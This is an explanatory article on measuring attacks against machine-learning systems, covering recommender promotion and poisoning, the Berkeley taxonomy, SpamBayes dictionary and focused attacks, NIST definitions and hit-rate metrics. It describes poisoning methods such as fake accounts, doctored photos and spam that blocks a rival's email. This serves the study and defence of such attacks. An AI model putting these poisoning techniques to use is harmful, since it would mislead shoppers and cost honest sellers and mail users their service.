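# Integrity and availability as separate measures of attacks on machine-learning systems

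## Ranking systems and the two kinds of harm an attack can do

A recommender system is software that picks the few items in a large catalogue that a particular person is likely to want, and ranks them. Shops use recommenders for products, app stores for apps and social networks for posts. A high rank is worth money, and some sellers cheat to get one. Their cheating can put an item where it does not belong, which security researchers call a loss of integrity. It can also make the list worse for everybody else, which they call a loss of availability. The two losses often occur together, but not always, and a test for one can miss the other.

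### From history and content to a score

A recommender uses the user's history, meaning what the person has clicked, bought or reviewed, and the content of each item, such as its photo, title and description. Training turns both into lists of numbers called embeddings. A user and an item get a high score when their embeddings point in the same direction. The score is usually the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results.

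Suppose the embeddings had only two entries, the first for summer wear and the second for winter wear. A shopper at (0.9, 0.1) and a sandal at (0.8, 0.2) give a score of 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The same shopper and a snow boot at (0.1, 0.9) give 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the sandal ranks above the boot. Real embeddings are much longer, and usually nobody can say what a single entry stands for. *Adversarial Item Promotion* (Liu and Larson, 2021) used 100 entries for two of the three recommenders it attacked.

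One of those two, VBPR, shows how history and content end up in a single number. Its score for user *u* and item *i* is

score(u, i) = α + βᵤ + βᵢ + γᵤ·γᵢ + θᵤ·EΦ(Xᵢ)

The first three terms are offsets. α is the same for everyone, βᵤ is specific to the user and βᵢ is specific to the item, so a popular item has a higher baseline score. The product γᵤ·γᵢ measures how well the user's taste matches what has been learned about the item from past interactions. In the last term, Φ(Xᵢ) is the output of an image-recognition network for the item's photo Xᵢ. The matrix E converts that output to the same length as θᵤ, which represents the user's visual taste. To set all these values, the training program repeatedly draws a user, an item the user has interacted with and an item the user has not, then adjusts the values so that the first item scores higher than the second.

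Other recommenders compute scores differently. AlexRank, the simplest of the three in Liu and Larson's study, measures how far an item's photo is from the photos of items the user has already interacted with. The feed of the social network X uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. According to ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post*, the transformer takes in the user's history and a batch of posts and outputs a probability for each kind of engagement.

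Whatever the formula, the system then sorts the items and shows the first N, called the top-N list. For that user on that visit, ranking an item at N + 1 has the same effect as removing it from the shop.

### Two stages, and items nobody has bought yet

Running the best model on every item for every visitor would take too much computation, so large platforms rank in stages. A fast first model picks candidates, and a slower, more accurate model puts them in order. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), a paper from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, gives typical sizes: retrieval selects thousands of items from a billion-scale catalogue, a quick scoring pass cuts them to hundreds, and a final model orders the rest, all within a few hundred milliseconds. The code that xAI (2026) released for X's feed also runs retrieval before ranking. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on graph-based recommenders, lists a further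 re-ranking stage, which adjusts the order for aims such as diversity, fairness and revenue.

The OneRec system replaces the stages with one generative model that produces recommendations directly. The ByteDance team kept the stages, partly because dropping the detailed item features that the ranking stages rely on can make recommendations substantially worse.

A first stage that relies on purchase records has no basis for picking an item that nobody has bought, and users will not buy an item they never see. Platforms therefore add some new items to the candidate set and let the second stage rank them. Liu and Larson modelled this arrangement with a first-stage model that chose 1,000 candidates for each user. They then injected a new item, and a second model that used photos ranked the whole set, so the new item had to compete with items the user was already likely to want.

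In the VBPR formula, βᵢ and γᵢ come from interactions. A new item has none, so only its photo can distinguish it from other new items. A recommender that computes embeddings from titles or descriptions can use text in the same way. An item with no interactions, which can be ranked only by its content, is called a cold item. Cold items are common. Liu and Larson used data on men's clothing from Amazon and second-hand fashion from Tradesy.com, and both data sets have only about two interactions per item. Many items on a second-hand site are one of a kind and may sell before they have much interaction history.

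A cold item's ranking depends on a photo supplied by the merchant who wants to sell it. Liu and Larson noted that a platform could protect older items by barring merchants from changing a photo once the item has begun to accumulate interactions, but this rule would not protect against a manipulated first photo.

### Who attacks, and by what route

Most attackers of ranking systems are sellers who want one of their own items ranked higher, which is called promotion. In demotion, the attacker pushes a rival's item down. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) classes both as targeted manipulation and distinguishes them from system degradation, where the attacker tries to spoil the recommendations as a whole. According to the paper, targeted attacks come mainly from individual vendors, while degradation often comes from competitors of the platform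 itself.

An attacker can get a product removed, not just demoted. *Amazon blocks UK seller's whole account 3 days after reinstating the listing* (Rijo, August 2026) describes two weeks of fake orders, refund demands and counterfeit complaints against one British seller, who also received fake one-star ratings. Amazon restored the listing and then closed the entire account. Whoever ran the campaign did not need to outrank the seller's product, because Amazon's own enforcement removed it from sale.

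Attack methods differ in whether they change the model. In a test-time attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model but not the model. For example, a merchant might adjust the pixels of a product photo until its embedding is close to that of a best-seller. In poisoning, the attacker changes the model by altering its training data, typically by using fake accounts to click on, buy or rate chosen items.

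Wang and colleagues formulate poisoning as two nested problems. In the inner problem, the platform trains its model on genuine and fake records. In the outer problem, the attacker revises the fake records so that training on them produces the model most useful to the attack. Since attackers rarely have the platform's real model, they may develop the attack on a substitute.

VBPR scores each item separately, so a doctored photo changes only that item's score. Other items keep their scores and can only lose their places in the list. By contrast, poisoned records can shift any value the model learns, including the embeddings of users and items the attacker did not target.

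Fake reviews can work by either route. Platforms such as Amazon use product ratings in their search rankings (Proserpio, Hollenbeck and He, 2021, *How Fake Customer Reviews Do — and Don't — Work*), so a bought five-star review can raise an item without any retraining. If the same review later enters the training data, it also poisons that data. Buying one takes no technical skill. In *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, Osborne (2026) found sellers openly recruiting reviewers on Facebook and paying them in free products or commissions.

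### Three merchants and one shopper

A hypothetical online shop has three merchants, Amir, Bea and Carl, who each sell one sandal and one winter boot. A shopper, Dana, is looking for sandals, and her screen fits three items. Without an attack, the recommender ranks the three sandals first and the three boots after them, with Carl's boot last. The table shows Dana's screen without an attack and under three different attacks.

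| Place | No attack | Carl doctors the photo of his sandal | A rival shop plants junk purchase records | Carl plants fake purchases of his boot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amir's sandal | Carl's sandal | Bea's boot | Carl's boot |
| 2 | Bea's sandal | Amir's sandal | Carl's boot | Amir's boot |
| 3 | Carl's sandal | Bea's sandal | Amir's boot | Bea's sandal |
| Sandals on screen | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

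The doctored photo moves Carl's sandal from third place to first, as he wanted. Amir's and Bea's sandals each drop one place, which may hurt both sellers, but Dana still sees every sandal in the shop and can buy the one she would have bought anyway.

The rival shop's junk records scramble the model when the shop under attack next retrains it, and Dana gets a screen of winter boots, one from each merchant. The boots have risen in the ranking, although nobody was trying to promote them. As the rival intended, Dana goes elsewhere and all three merchants lose the sale.

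Carl's fake purchases do both kinds of harm. His boot jumps from last place to first, and two of the three sandals disappear from the screen. The boot takes the place of only one sandal. The other disappears because the fake purchases also change the scores of items Carl has no interest in.

An evaluator who tracks only the promoted item will record two successful attacks here and miss the junk records, which did the most damage to the shop. One who counts only the sandals on Dana's screen will catch the junk records but judge the doctored photo harmless. Adding the two results together doesn't solve this, because an attack that only promotes an item could then get the same total as one that only does damage. An evaluation needs to measure separately how far the attacked item moved and what happened to the items that weren't attacked. Liu and Larson accordingly computed the change in hit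 rate (the share of users whose top-N list contains a given item) separately for the cold items they were promoting and for ordinary items.

### Cheating on the App Store

According to Apple (2025), the usual methods of manipulating App Store rankings are bots and paid services that inflate download numbers, and fake five-star reviews. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company processed more than 1.3 billion ratings and reviews in 2025 and blocked close to 195 million of them, about 15%, as fraudulent. It also kept nearly 7,800 deceptive apps out of search results and another 11,500 off the store's charts, compared with just over 7,400 kept off the charts in 2024.

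A developer who cheats to get an app onto a chart gains visibility and therefore downloads. The developer whose app would otherwise have held that place loses them, and users get a worse guide to which apps are good. Apple presents its removals as protecting honest developers, but its figures count only what it caught. They measure neither of the two harms, because they don't show how high the removed apps had climbed or would have climbed, or what honest developers lost to the apps that got through.

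*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) estimates the losses from fake reviews on Amazon. It models shoppers who judge quality from reviews they only partly trust, and simulates different policies towards fakes. In the simulations, fake reviews moved sales from honest to dishonest sellers, left shoppers worse off and ultimately hurt the platform too. Most of the shoppers' loss came from misinformation, because false praise led them to buy worse products. Mistrust also led them into mistakes, and it can affect products whose sellers never cheated, because shoppers who doubt all ratings discount the honest ones too. But when ratings count for less, sellers compete harder on price, and in the model this largely made up for the harm that mistrust did to shoppers.

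The platform's interests differ from those of its honest sellers. Quietly finding and deleting fakes, which UCLA Anderson Review describes as Amazon's current practice, costs the platform more revenue in the short run than any other policy, because it ends the inflated sales without restoring confidence in the ratings. In the model, the platform earns the most by convincing the public that it polices strictly while blocking only enough fakes to make that believable.

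## What integrity and availability mean in machine-learning security

Computer security has traditionally protected three properties of a system: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Roughly, these mean that secrets stay secret, nobody tampers with the system, and authorized people can use it. Researchers began applying these terms to machine learning in the 2000s, when they were mostly concerned with filters that sorted email or network traffic into harmful and harmless. Integrity and availability have since gained other meanings, and papers on recommender systems do not use the original ones.

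### The Berkeley taxonomy

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the original scheme in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) for intrusion detection systems, which monitor a network for break-ins. They extended it in *The security of machine learning* (2010) and tried it on a spam filter. Both papers describe an attack by its position on three axes.

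- **Influence** is what the attacker can change. A causative attack alters the training data and therefore the model, which makes it a poisoning attack. An exploratory attack leaves the model as it is, like the test-time attacks on product photos.
- **Security violation** is the kind of harm, either to integrity or to availability.
- **Specificity** is how particular the attacker is. In a targeted attack only one input matters, or a few. In an indiscriminate attack any input from a broad class will do. The authors regard this axis as a spectrum.

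The definitions of integrity and availability violations depend on the errors a filter can make. If "positive" means harmful, a false negative is a harmful input that the filter lets through, and a false positive is a harmless input that it blocks. Integrity attacks work through false negatives, as when a virus gets past a scanner. Availability attacks usually work through false positives, because blocking harmless input denies service to legitimate users.

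Availability attacks are sometimes defined more broadly than by false positives. In the 2006 paper, they cause so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes unusable. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), a later paper by some of the same researchers, gives this broad definition in a list and the false-positive one in the explanation below it. An attacker can also deny service without causing any error. According to the 2010 paper, spam filters that analyse images need much more time per message, so a flood of emails with images could delay or even block mail.

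The axes are independent, so they yield eight classes of attack. The table gives the 2010 paper's four spam examples. Each has a targeted and an indiscriminate version, so they cover all eight classes.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Send harmless emails containing the words of a coming spam campaign, so that the filter learns to pass them | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block normal mail |
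| Exploratory | Disguise a spam with misspellings or synonyms until it gets through | Send spam with the victim's address as the sender, so that bounces and angry replies bury the victim's real mail |

In a simple causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages mean different things, but a filter that only considers individual words can't distinguish them.

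### How the axes shape the defender's costs

Barreno and colleagues model an attack as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker chooses how to generate the inputs that the trained model will face and, in a causative attack, also how to corrupt the training data. After training, the defender's loss is a sum over all the evaluation inputs:

total cost = Σ C(x, f(x), y)

Here x is an input, f(x) is the label the model gives it, y is its true label and C is the cost of that combination. The influence axis determines which moves the attacker can make, and the other two axes determine where C is high. C is high for false negatives in an integrity attack and for false positives in an availability attack. It is high for only a few inputs in a targeted attack and for a wide range of inputs in an indiscriminate attack.

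Like a combined score for the attacks on Dana's screen, this total can hide which property failed. It also depends on the weights. Suppose a firm gives a weight of 1 to each spam email that reaches an inbox and 10 to each good email lost. One attack lets 200 spam emails through and another loses 20 good emails, so both total 200. If the weight for a lost email were 5, the second attack would total 100, half as much as the first.

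### SpamBayes and the dictionary attack

The group tested the availability column of the taxonomy on SpamBayes, a free spam filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. The first results appeared in 2008, from Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. SpamBayes learns from emails that carry a label of spam or good, and gives every word w a raw score:

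P(w) = s / (s + g)

Here s is the fraction of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and g is the same fraction for good messages. Word scores range from 0 for a word found only in good mail to 1 for a word found only in spam. SpamBayes makes the scores of words that are rare in the training set less extreme, then combines the most informative words into a score for the whole message. By default it labels a message good up to 0.15, unsure up to 0.9, and spam above that.

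In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends the victim emails that contain a whole dictionary. The emails really are spam, so they enter the training set as spam, and every word in them becomes more suspicious. Take a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 good emails, and a word that occurs in ten good emails and no spam. Its raw score is 0. After 101 attack emails, about 1% of the total, s is 101/5,101, or about 0.0198, while g is still 10/5,000, or 0.002. The score is now

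0.0198 / (0.0198 + 0.002) ≈ 0.91

The attack raises the spam score of a more common word, found in 500 good emails and 50 spams, only from 0.09 to 0.23. Huang and colleagues describe a trade-off for the attacker, because rare words have the easiest scores to distort but seldom appear in later mail.

The 2010 paper reports the effect of attack emails when they made up 1% of training sets of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam. "Usenet" is a list of common words from online newsgroups, including slang and misspellings that an English dictionary lacks. The attack with every possible word isn't feasible, but it gives an upper limit.

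| Attack | Good mail labelled good | Good mail labelled unsure | Good mail labelled spam | Spam labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

In the 2008 experiments, the Usenet attack caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of good mail at the same 1% contamination of a 10,000-message training set. Counting messages understates the attack's size because the attack emails were very long. At 2% contamination, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined.

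The last column of the table shows that SpamBayes caught more spam after each attack than before. An evaluator who counted only false negatives would have concluded that poisoning improved the filter, even though it no longer labeled between a third and nearly all of the good mail as good.

The attacker may still have wanted to get spam through. Nelson and colleagues expect that a victim who loses enough good mail will switch the filter off and then see all the spam. The Berkeley scheme classifies this as an availability attack because it sorts attacks by the error the filter makes, not by what the attacker ultimately gains.

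The group also tried a focused attack, which aims to block one particular email. In their example, a contractor wants to stop a rival's bid from reaching a client. The contractor sends the client spam containing the names of the rival's company, products and employees, and after retraining the filter is more likely to block the bid. In the 2010 tests, again at 1% contamination, the filter still labeled 78% of target emails good when the attacker guessed a tenth of their words. When the attacker guessed half the words, the filter labeled only 5.8% good, 71% unsure and 23% spam. When the attacker guessed all of them, it labeled 86% spam.

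### NIST's definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its current terminology in March 2025. In it, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, treat predictive systems separately from generative ones such as chatbots. For predictive systems they define two violations that matter here:

- An **availability breakdown** is deliberate interference that stops other users or processes from getting timely and reliable access to the system's services.
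- An **integrity violation** is deliberate interference that makes the system fail at its intended task and produce predictions that suit the attacker.

Their third violation, privacy compromise, covers leaks of training data or of the model itself.

Neither definition mentions false positives or false negatives, so both can apply to systems that have no harmful class to detect. Because the definition of availability includes the word "timely", it also covers energy-latency attacks, in which the attacker sends queries that make a model use more energy or take longer to respond. The attacker needs only the ability to send queries. The service could fail even if every prediction were correct, so measures of accuracy would not show the failure.

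NIST's wording is close to that of *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of machine-learning security. *SoK* defines integrity attacks as those that produce outputs of the attacker's choosing, and availability attacks as those that keep people from getting meaningful outputs. It adds that availability is "ill defined for a model in isolation" and makes sense only for the whole system in use. A model considered on its own has no users who could be denied its outputs.

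The same survey gives false positives in face recognition as an example of an integrity attack. The error type is the reverse of the Berkeley scheme's, but both schemes treat letting in the wrong thing as a loss of integrity. The name of that error depends on what the application counts as positive. In face recognition, a positive means "this is the right person", so a false positive lets in an impostor, whereas a spam filter's positive means "block", so a false positive shuts out something harmless.

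Poisoning can violate availability or integrity under NIST's definitions, so knowing that a data set was poisoned is not enough to tell which property suffered. An attacker who controls part of the training data can degrade the model in general, which is an availability breakdown. The attacker can also change the predictions for a few chosen inputs, or plant a backdoor that makes the model misclassify any input carrying a hidden pattern. Both of these are integrity violations. NIST also lists clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker can alter training examples but not their labels, under both headings.

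### Availability as accuracy over all inputs

Much of the research on poisoning uses yet another distinction, in which an availability attack lowers a model's accuracy over all inputs and an integrity attack causes errors on chosen inputs while the model stays accurate on the rest. *HINT* (2023), a paper on defending against poisoning, uses "untargeted" and "availability" as synonyms, and does the same with "targeted" and "integrity". *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) makes nearly the same distinction but puts backdoors in a separate category. NIST's chapter on poisoning also uses this distinction, although the document defines the terms more broadly earlier on.

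*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) cites the 2010 Berkeley paper for this distinction, but that paper has a different one. It keeps the kind of harm and the number of inputs on separate axes, which for a spam filter gives four combinations:

| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | One chosen spam gets through | Any of many spams gets through |
| Availability | One chosen good email is lost | Good mail in general is lost |

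In the newer usage, which merges the axes, every targeted attack counts as an integrity attack and every indiscriminate attack counts as an availability attack. This matches the Berkeley labels in only two of the four cells.

The merger is understandable because most of this research concerns image classifiers, where usually neither class is harmful. When a model mistakes a cat for a dog, it doesn't matter whether the error counts as a false negative or a false positive, so researchers need only measure how many images the model gets wrong. The defender of a filter, though, needs to know whether its errors admit harmful inputs or block legitimate ones, and merging the two measures loses that information.

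The group's own defence tests whether adding each new email to the training set makes the filter less accurate on a sample of known messages, and rejects the email if so. According to Barreno and colleagues, it removed every dictionary-attack email but only 7% to 25% of the focused-attack emails, depending on how much of the target the attacker had guessed. The gap comes from the attacks' specificity, because an attack on one future email hardly affects the filter's accuracy on the sample. The kind of harm doesn't explain it, since both attacks cause the loss of good mail. But a defender who knew only an attack's specificity would not know whether to look for spam in the inbox or for good mail in the spam folder.

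Attacks on a group of inputs are also hard to place on a merged axis. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) extends the term "availability attack" to poisoning that ruins a model's accuracy on one class but preserves it on the others. By the definition in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, that is closer to an integrity attack. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) places attacks on a subpopulation, such as one demographic group in a data set, between availability attacks and targeted ones. As the attacked group grows, the label must change from integrity to availability at some point, although the kind of harm stays the same.

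*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, classifies the security violation separately from the set of inputs the attacker wants misclassified. It counts an attack as an integrity violation if malicious activity escapes detection and normal operation continues, and as an availability violation if legitimate users lose service. NIST based its classification of poisoning partly on this framework, but its chapter links availability to indiscriminate attacks.

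The contractor's attack on a rival's bid gets a different answer under each usage:

| Usage | Integrity is lost when | Availability is lost when | The attack on the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, by type of error | Harmful input gets in | Harmless input stays out | Availability |
| NIST's general definitions, by effect | Predictions suit the attacker | Others lose timely, reliable access | Both |
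| Poisoning research, by number of inputs | Chosen inputs go wrong | Accuracy falls over all inputs | Integrity |

Nelson and colleagues call this attack a targeted availability attack because it causes a legitimate email to be lost. Under NIST's general definitions, it is an integrity violation because the filter gives the bid the label the contractor wanted. It is arguably also an availability breakdown under those definitions, because the client can no longer rely on the mail service. Poisoning research would class it as an integrity attack because the filter misclassifies one chosen email and the rest of the mail is unaffected. Readers therefore need to know which usage a paper follows to interpret a claim that a defence "stops availability attacks".

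### From filters to rankings

Barreno and colleagues limited their analysis to systems with two classes. They wrote that extending it to more classes was not straightforward, and left both that and real-valued outputs to future work. A recommender's scores are real-valued, and its catalogue contains no harmful class. In the earlier example of three merchants, nothing is wrong with Carl's sandal except its place in the list.

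The Berkeley definitions fit a top-N list most closely if we treat the list as a filter that lets N items through. An item that an attack gets onto the list is then a false negative, and an item that should have been on the list but lost its place is a false positive. Unlike an inbox, which can let in spam without losing any good email, a top-N list has exactly N places, so every item promoted into it pushes another one out. Under these definitions, a successful promotion into the list therefore always causes some loss of availability as well.

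Demotion is harder to classify. If Carl plants fake records to get Bea's sandal off Dana's screen, the system shuts out a harmless item, so in Berkeley terms this is a targeted availability attack. In a very similar example from the 2010 paper, an unscrupulous merchant wants an intrusion filter to block customers on their way to a competitor's web store.

Papers on recommender systems classify demotion the other way. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) define an integrity attack as one that raises or lowers the popularity of chosen items, and an availability attack as one that makes the system's predictions as wrong as possible overall. They also allow for attacks that mix the two aims. Wang and colleagues similarly separate targeted manipulation, which includes demotion, from system degradation.

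The Berkeley label has some merit, because Bea is a legitimate user of the platform and she loses its service. Shoppers who would have bought her sandal lose something too. If demotion counts only against integrity, a platform could report perfect availability while an honest seller gets no customers.

For measurement, however, the recommender papers' label works better. Promotion and demotion move the chosen item in opposite directions, so one measure of how far it moved covers both. An availability score has to detect harm to everyone else, and including the demoted item would mix that harm with the attacker's success. Averaging over the catalogue would also hide the demotion. If Bea's sandal were one of 10,000 items and its hit rate fell from 20% to zero, the average hit rate would fall by only 0.002 percentage points. Another item would take the sandal's place on each screen and cancel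 out even that drop, so the average would show no harm.

### The definitions used from here on

From here on, **integrity** means that an attacker has not changed a system's outputs to serve their own purpose. In ranking, it means that an attack has not moved any item above or below its proper place. **Availability** means that a system stays useful to everyone except the attacker during an attack.

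Taken literally, the ranking version of integrity would also cover an item that drops one place even though the attacker wasn't targeting it. Evaluators therefore use different items for each measure. They measure integrity on the items the attacker chose to raise or lower. They measure availability on **ordinary items**, which no attacker is trying to promote, and exclude any item an attacker is trying to demote. Harm to users, items or inputs that the attacker wasn't targeting is called **collateral damage**.

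An attacker who only wants to wreck the service, like the rival shop that submits junk purchase records, is not targeting a particular item, so the attack reduces only availability. Energy-latency attacks also reduce availability, but they may leave the rankings unchanged, so an evaluator has to time the system to detect them.

These definitions classify losses rather than attacks, because one attack can cause both kinds of loss. The contractor's spam causes a loss of integrity when it makes the filter block the rival's bid, and a loss of availability if it also makes the filter block an unrelated invoice.

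## Measuring integrity: how far the promoted item rises

An evaluator measures the loss of integrity in a ranking by comparing the promoted item's position with and without the attack. Suppose a shop has 1,000 users and shows each a list of five items. The promoted item appears in 2 of the lists without the attack and in 302 with it. Its hit rate, HR@5, rises from 2/1,000 = 0.002 to 302/1,000 = 0.302, an increase of 30 percentage points.

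This change does not depend on how high the item ranks within the 302 lists, or on whether it moved for the other 698 users. Researchers therefore also use several other measures, some based on scores and some on ranks.

### Six measures and what each can miss

For a user u, let s(u) be the score the system predicts for the promoted item, and r(u) the item's rank, with 1 at the top. A prime, as in s′(u), marks a value under attack, and n is the number of users counted. The expression 1[r(u) ≤ N] equals 1 if the item is in the user's top-N list and 0 otherwise.

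| Measure | Formula | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction shift | (1/n) Σ [s′(u) − s(u)] | Whether the item's rank changed |
| Average rank | (1/n) Σ r(u) | Whether the item entered any list |
| Hit rate (HR@N) | (1/n) Σ 1[r(u) ≤ N] | The item's place within the list, and any movement below it |
| Change in hit rate | HR′@N − HR@N | The same |
| Mean reciprocal rank (MRR@N) | (1/n) Σ 1[r(u) ≤ N] / r(u) | Movement below the list |
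| NDCG@N | (1/n) Σ 1[r(u) ≤ N] / log₂(r(u) + 1) | Movement below the list |

A higher score does not always bring a higher rank. If an attack lifts a film's predicted rating from 2.0 to 3.0 stars and the next film up has 3.2, the prediction shift is a full star but the order stays the same. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005) pointed out in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* that the attack may also change the scores of competing items. Prediction shift is harder to interpret outside rating systems, because scores such as dot products have no fixed scale and can differ greatly in size between recommenders.

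An item's average rank can improve without any user seeing the item. Suppose the shop sells 10,000 items and the promoted one normally ranks 5,000th. If an attack moves it to third place for 302 of 1,000 users and leaves it 5,000th for the rest, its average rank improves to about 3,491. An attack that moved it to 3,491st place for every user would produce the same average but a hit rate of zero.

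*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports both average rank and hit rate. When the attack promoted books in a catalogue of 20,679, the hit rate at 20 reached about 1%, while the average rank was about 19,650. The promoted book reached the top 20 for roughly one user in a hundred and remained near the bottom of the catalogue for most of the others.

A smaller number means a better rank, so Wang and colleagues subtract the rank after the attack from the rank before it to make a rise positive. Their survey also defines prediction shift as the value before minus the value after, which, taken literally, makes a successful promotion negative. Checking the sign before comparing papers is therefore worthwhile.

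Reciprocal rank and NDCG are higher when the promoted item is nearer the top of the list. First place scores 1 under both measures, second place scores 0.5 under reciprocal rank and 0.63 under NDCG, and fifth place scores 0.2 and 0.39. If the promoted item in the shop came first in all 302 lists, MRR@5 and NDCG@5 would both be 0.302. If it came fifth in all of them, the hit rate would be the same, but MRR@5 would be 0.060 and NDCG@5 would be 0.117.

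NDCG divides a list's credit by the credit of an ideal list. This version counts only the promoted item as relevant, so the ideal list has that item on top and a credit of 1/log₂(2) = 1, and the division changes nothing. A high value is therefore good for the attacker, unlike a high NDCG for the items users want, which is good for users.

Both measures combine how many lists an item enters with how high it ranks in them. An item that is first in 100 lists gets the same MRR@5 as one that is second in 200. Dividing MRR by the hit rate isolates the item's rank in the lists it entered. In one experiment by Mao and colleagues, fake accounts promote a "trigger" item that is easy to recommend, and link the real target to it by interacting with both. A setting called α controls how much of the effort goes directly into the target. When α rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the hit rate fell from 1.04% to 0.98%,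 but MRR rose from 0.168% to 0.179%. The target's typical position in the lists it entered, measured by the harmonic mean, therefore improved from 6.2 to 5.5.

### Why accuracy scores could not show promotion

Researchers originally judged recommenders by how accurately they predicted ratings. In *Promoting Recommendations*, O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2002) objected that comparisons of algorithms had left out robustness, the ability to make good predictions from noisy data. They argued that malicious users were one source of the noise. In *Robust Collaborative Recommendation*, Burke, O'Mahony and Hurley (2011) date active research on the problem to 2002.

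The standard accuracy measure was mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between predicted and actual ratings on data held back from training. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) tested whether promoting items changes MAE. They used about a million ratings of 3,404 films from MovieLens, their research group's film recommendation site, and added 25 to 100 fake accounts to the 7,463 real ones. Every fake account gave the top rating to 22 target films and plausible ratings to all the others. "RandomBots" drew the other ratings from around the overall mean, and "AverageBots" drew them from around each film's own mean.

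The attacks targeted two algorithms. The user-user algorithm predicts a person's rating from the ratings of people with similar tastes, while the item-item algorithm uses the person's own ratings of similar films. With 100 AverageBots against the user-user algorithm, mean absolute error (MAE) rose by only 0.019 on the five-point scale. Predicted ratings of the target films rose by 1.3 points, and the films appeared in top-40 lists 1,918% more often, from an average of 0.57 of the 22 films per list to about 11.5.

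MAE hardly moved because it averages the error over all ratings, and the 22 films had only about 1% of them. If every prediction for those ratings had become 1.3 points worse, MAE would have risen by about 0.013. One of the films had no ratings. An attacker could have put it, or any other item without ratings, at the top of every list without adding to the error, because there was no real rating to compare with the prediction.

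Lam and Riedl found the evidence insufficient to say whether accuracy measures are useful for detecting attacks, since some of the increases in MAE were as large as the differences that researchers treat as significant when they compare algorithms. But an operator who sees MAE rise can't tell from that which item an attacker promoted, whereas evaluators who run the attack themselves can look directly at the promoted item.

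### From predicted ratings to places in a list

The first measures of promotion were based on predicted ratings. According to Lam and Riedl, the 2002 paper defined "power of attack" as the share of predictions for target items that the attack failed to move to the desired value, such as five stars, so a low figure meant a strong attack. The 2002 team later used the same name for the average change in the prediction. Lam and Riedl called this second measure "prediction shift" to avoid confusion.

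The original measure performed poorly on the item-item algorithm, which seldom predicts a rating at either end of the scale. It stayed at 0.999 or 1.000 in every promotion attack, as if nothing had happened, although the target films' appearances in top-40 lists more than doubled each time. Prediction shift did register these attacks, but it ranked them differently from a count of appearances:

| Attack on the item-item algorithm | Prediction shift | Change in top-40 appearances |
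|---|---|---|
| 25 AverageBots | 0.363 | +158% |
| 100 AverageBots | 0.471 | +117% |
| 100 RandomBots | 0.069 | +229% |

AverageBots raised the target films' scores more than RandomBots did but put them in fewer lists. RandomBots barely changed the average score, yet had the largest effect on the lists. One possible reason is that opposite changes can cancel out in an average. In small examples, promoting an item to some users could lower its score for others. The average list of 40 films contained only 0.24 target films before the attack, so even a 229% increase brought that number to about 0.8.

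Lam and Riedl introduced expected top-N occupancy, the average number of target items in a user's top-N list. With a single target, this equals the hit rate. The measure handles ties, which are common when a system predicts ratings in stars. If three items tie for the last two places in a list, each has a 2/3 chance of appearing and counts as 2/3 of an item.

Mobasher and colleagues reported hit rate alongside prediction shift the following year, and plotted the hit rate before the attack as a baseline. Their paper also showed that the item-item algorithm, which Lam and Riedl had recommended partly for its resistance to fake ratings, was less safe than it had seemed. The same four researchers later concluded from extensive simulations, in *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), that both kinds of algorithm are highly vulnerable to particular attacks.

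### Whose lists and which items

Hit rates from different papers are often not comparable, because the papers count different users. All of them have to exclude the attacker's fake accounts, but they differ on whether to include real users who have already interacted with the promoted item. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, count all normal users. Their system recommends only items that a user has not yet rated, so users who have already rated the promoted item can never be hits but still count in the denominator. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, count only users who have not interacted with the item.

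If 200 of the shop's 1,000 users already owned the promoted item and the shop never recommended it to them, the same 302 hits would give a hit rate of 302/1,000 = 0.302 among all users and 302/800 = 0.378 among users who didn't already own it. The two rates are equal for a cold item, since nobody has interacted with it.

An attacker may also care only about some users. Mobasher and colleagues designed an attack on people who had given high ratings to at least three of five well-known horror and suspense films, such as *Psycho* and *Jaws*. The fake accounts gave top ratings to those films and to the target. Against the item-item algorithm, the hit rate was much higher within this group than among all users, so the average over all users would have understated what the attacker achieved.

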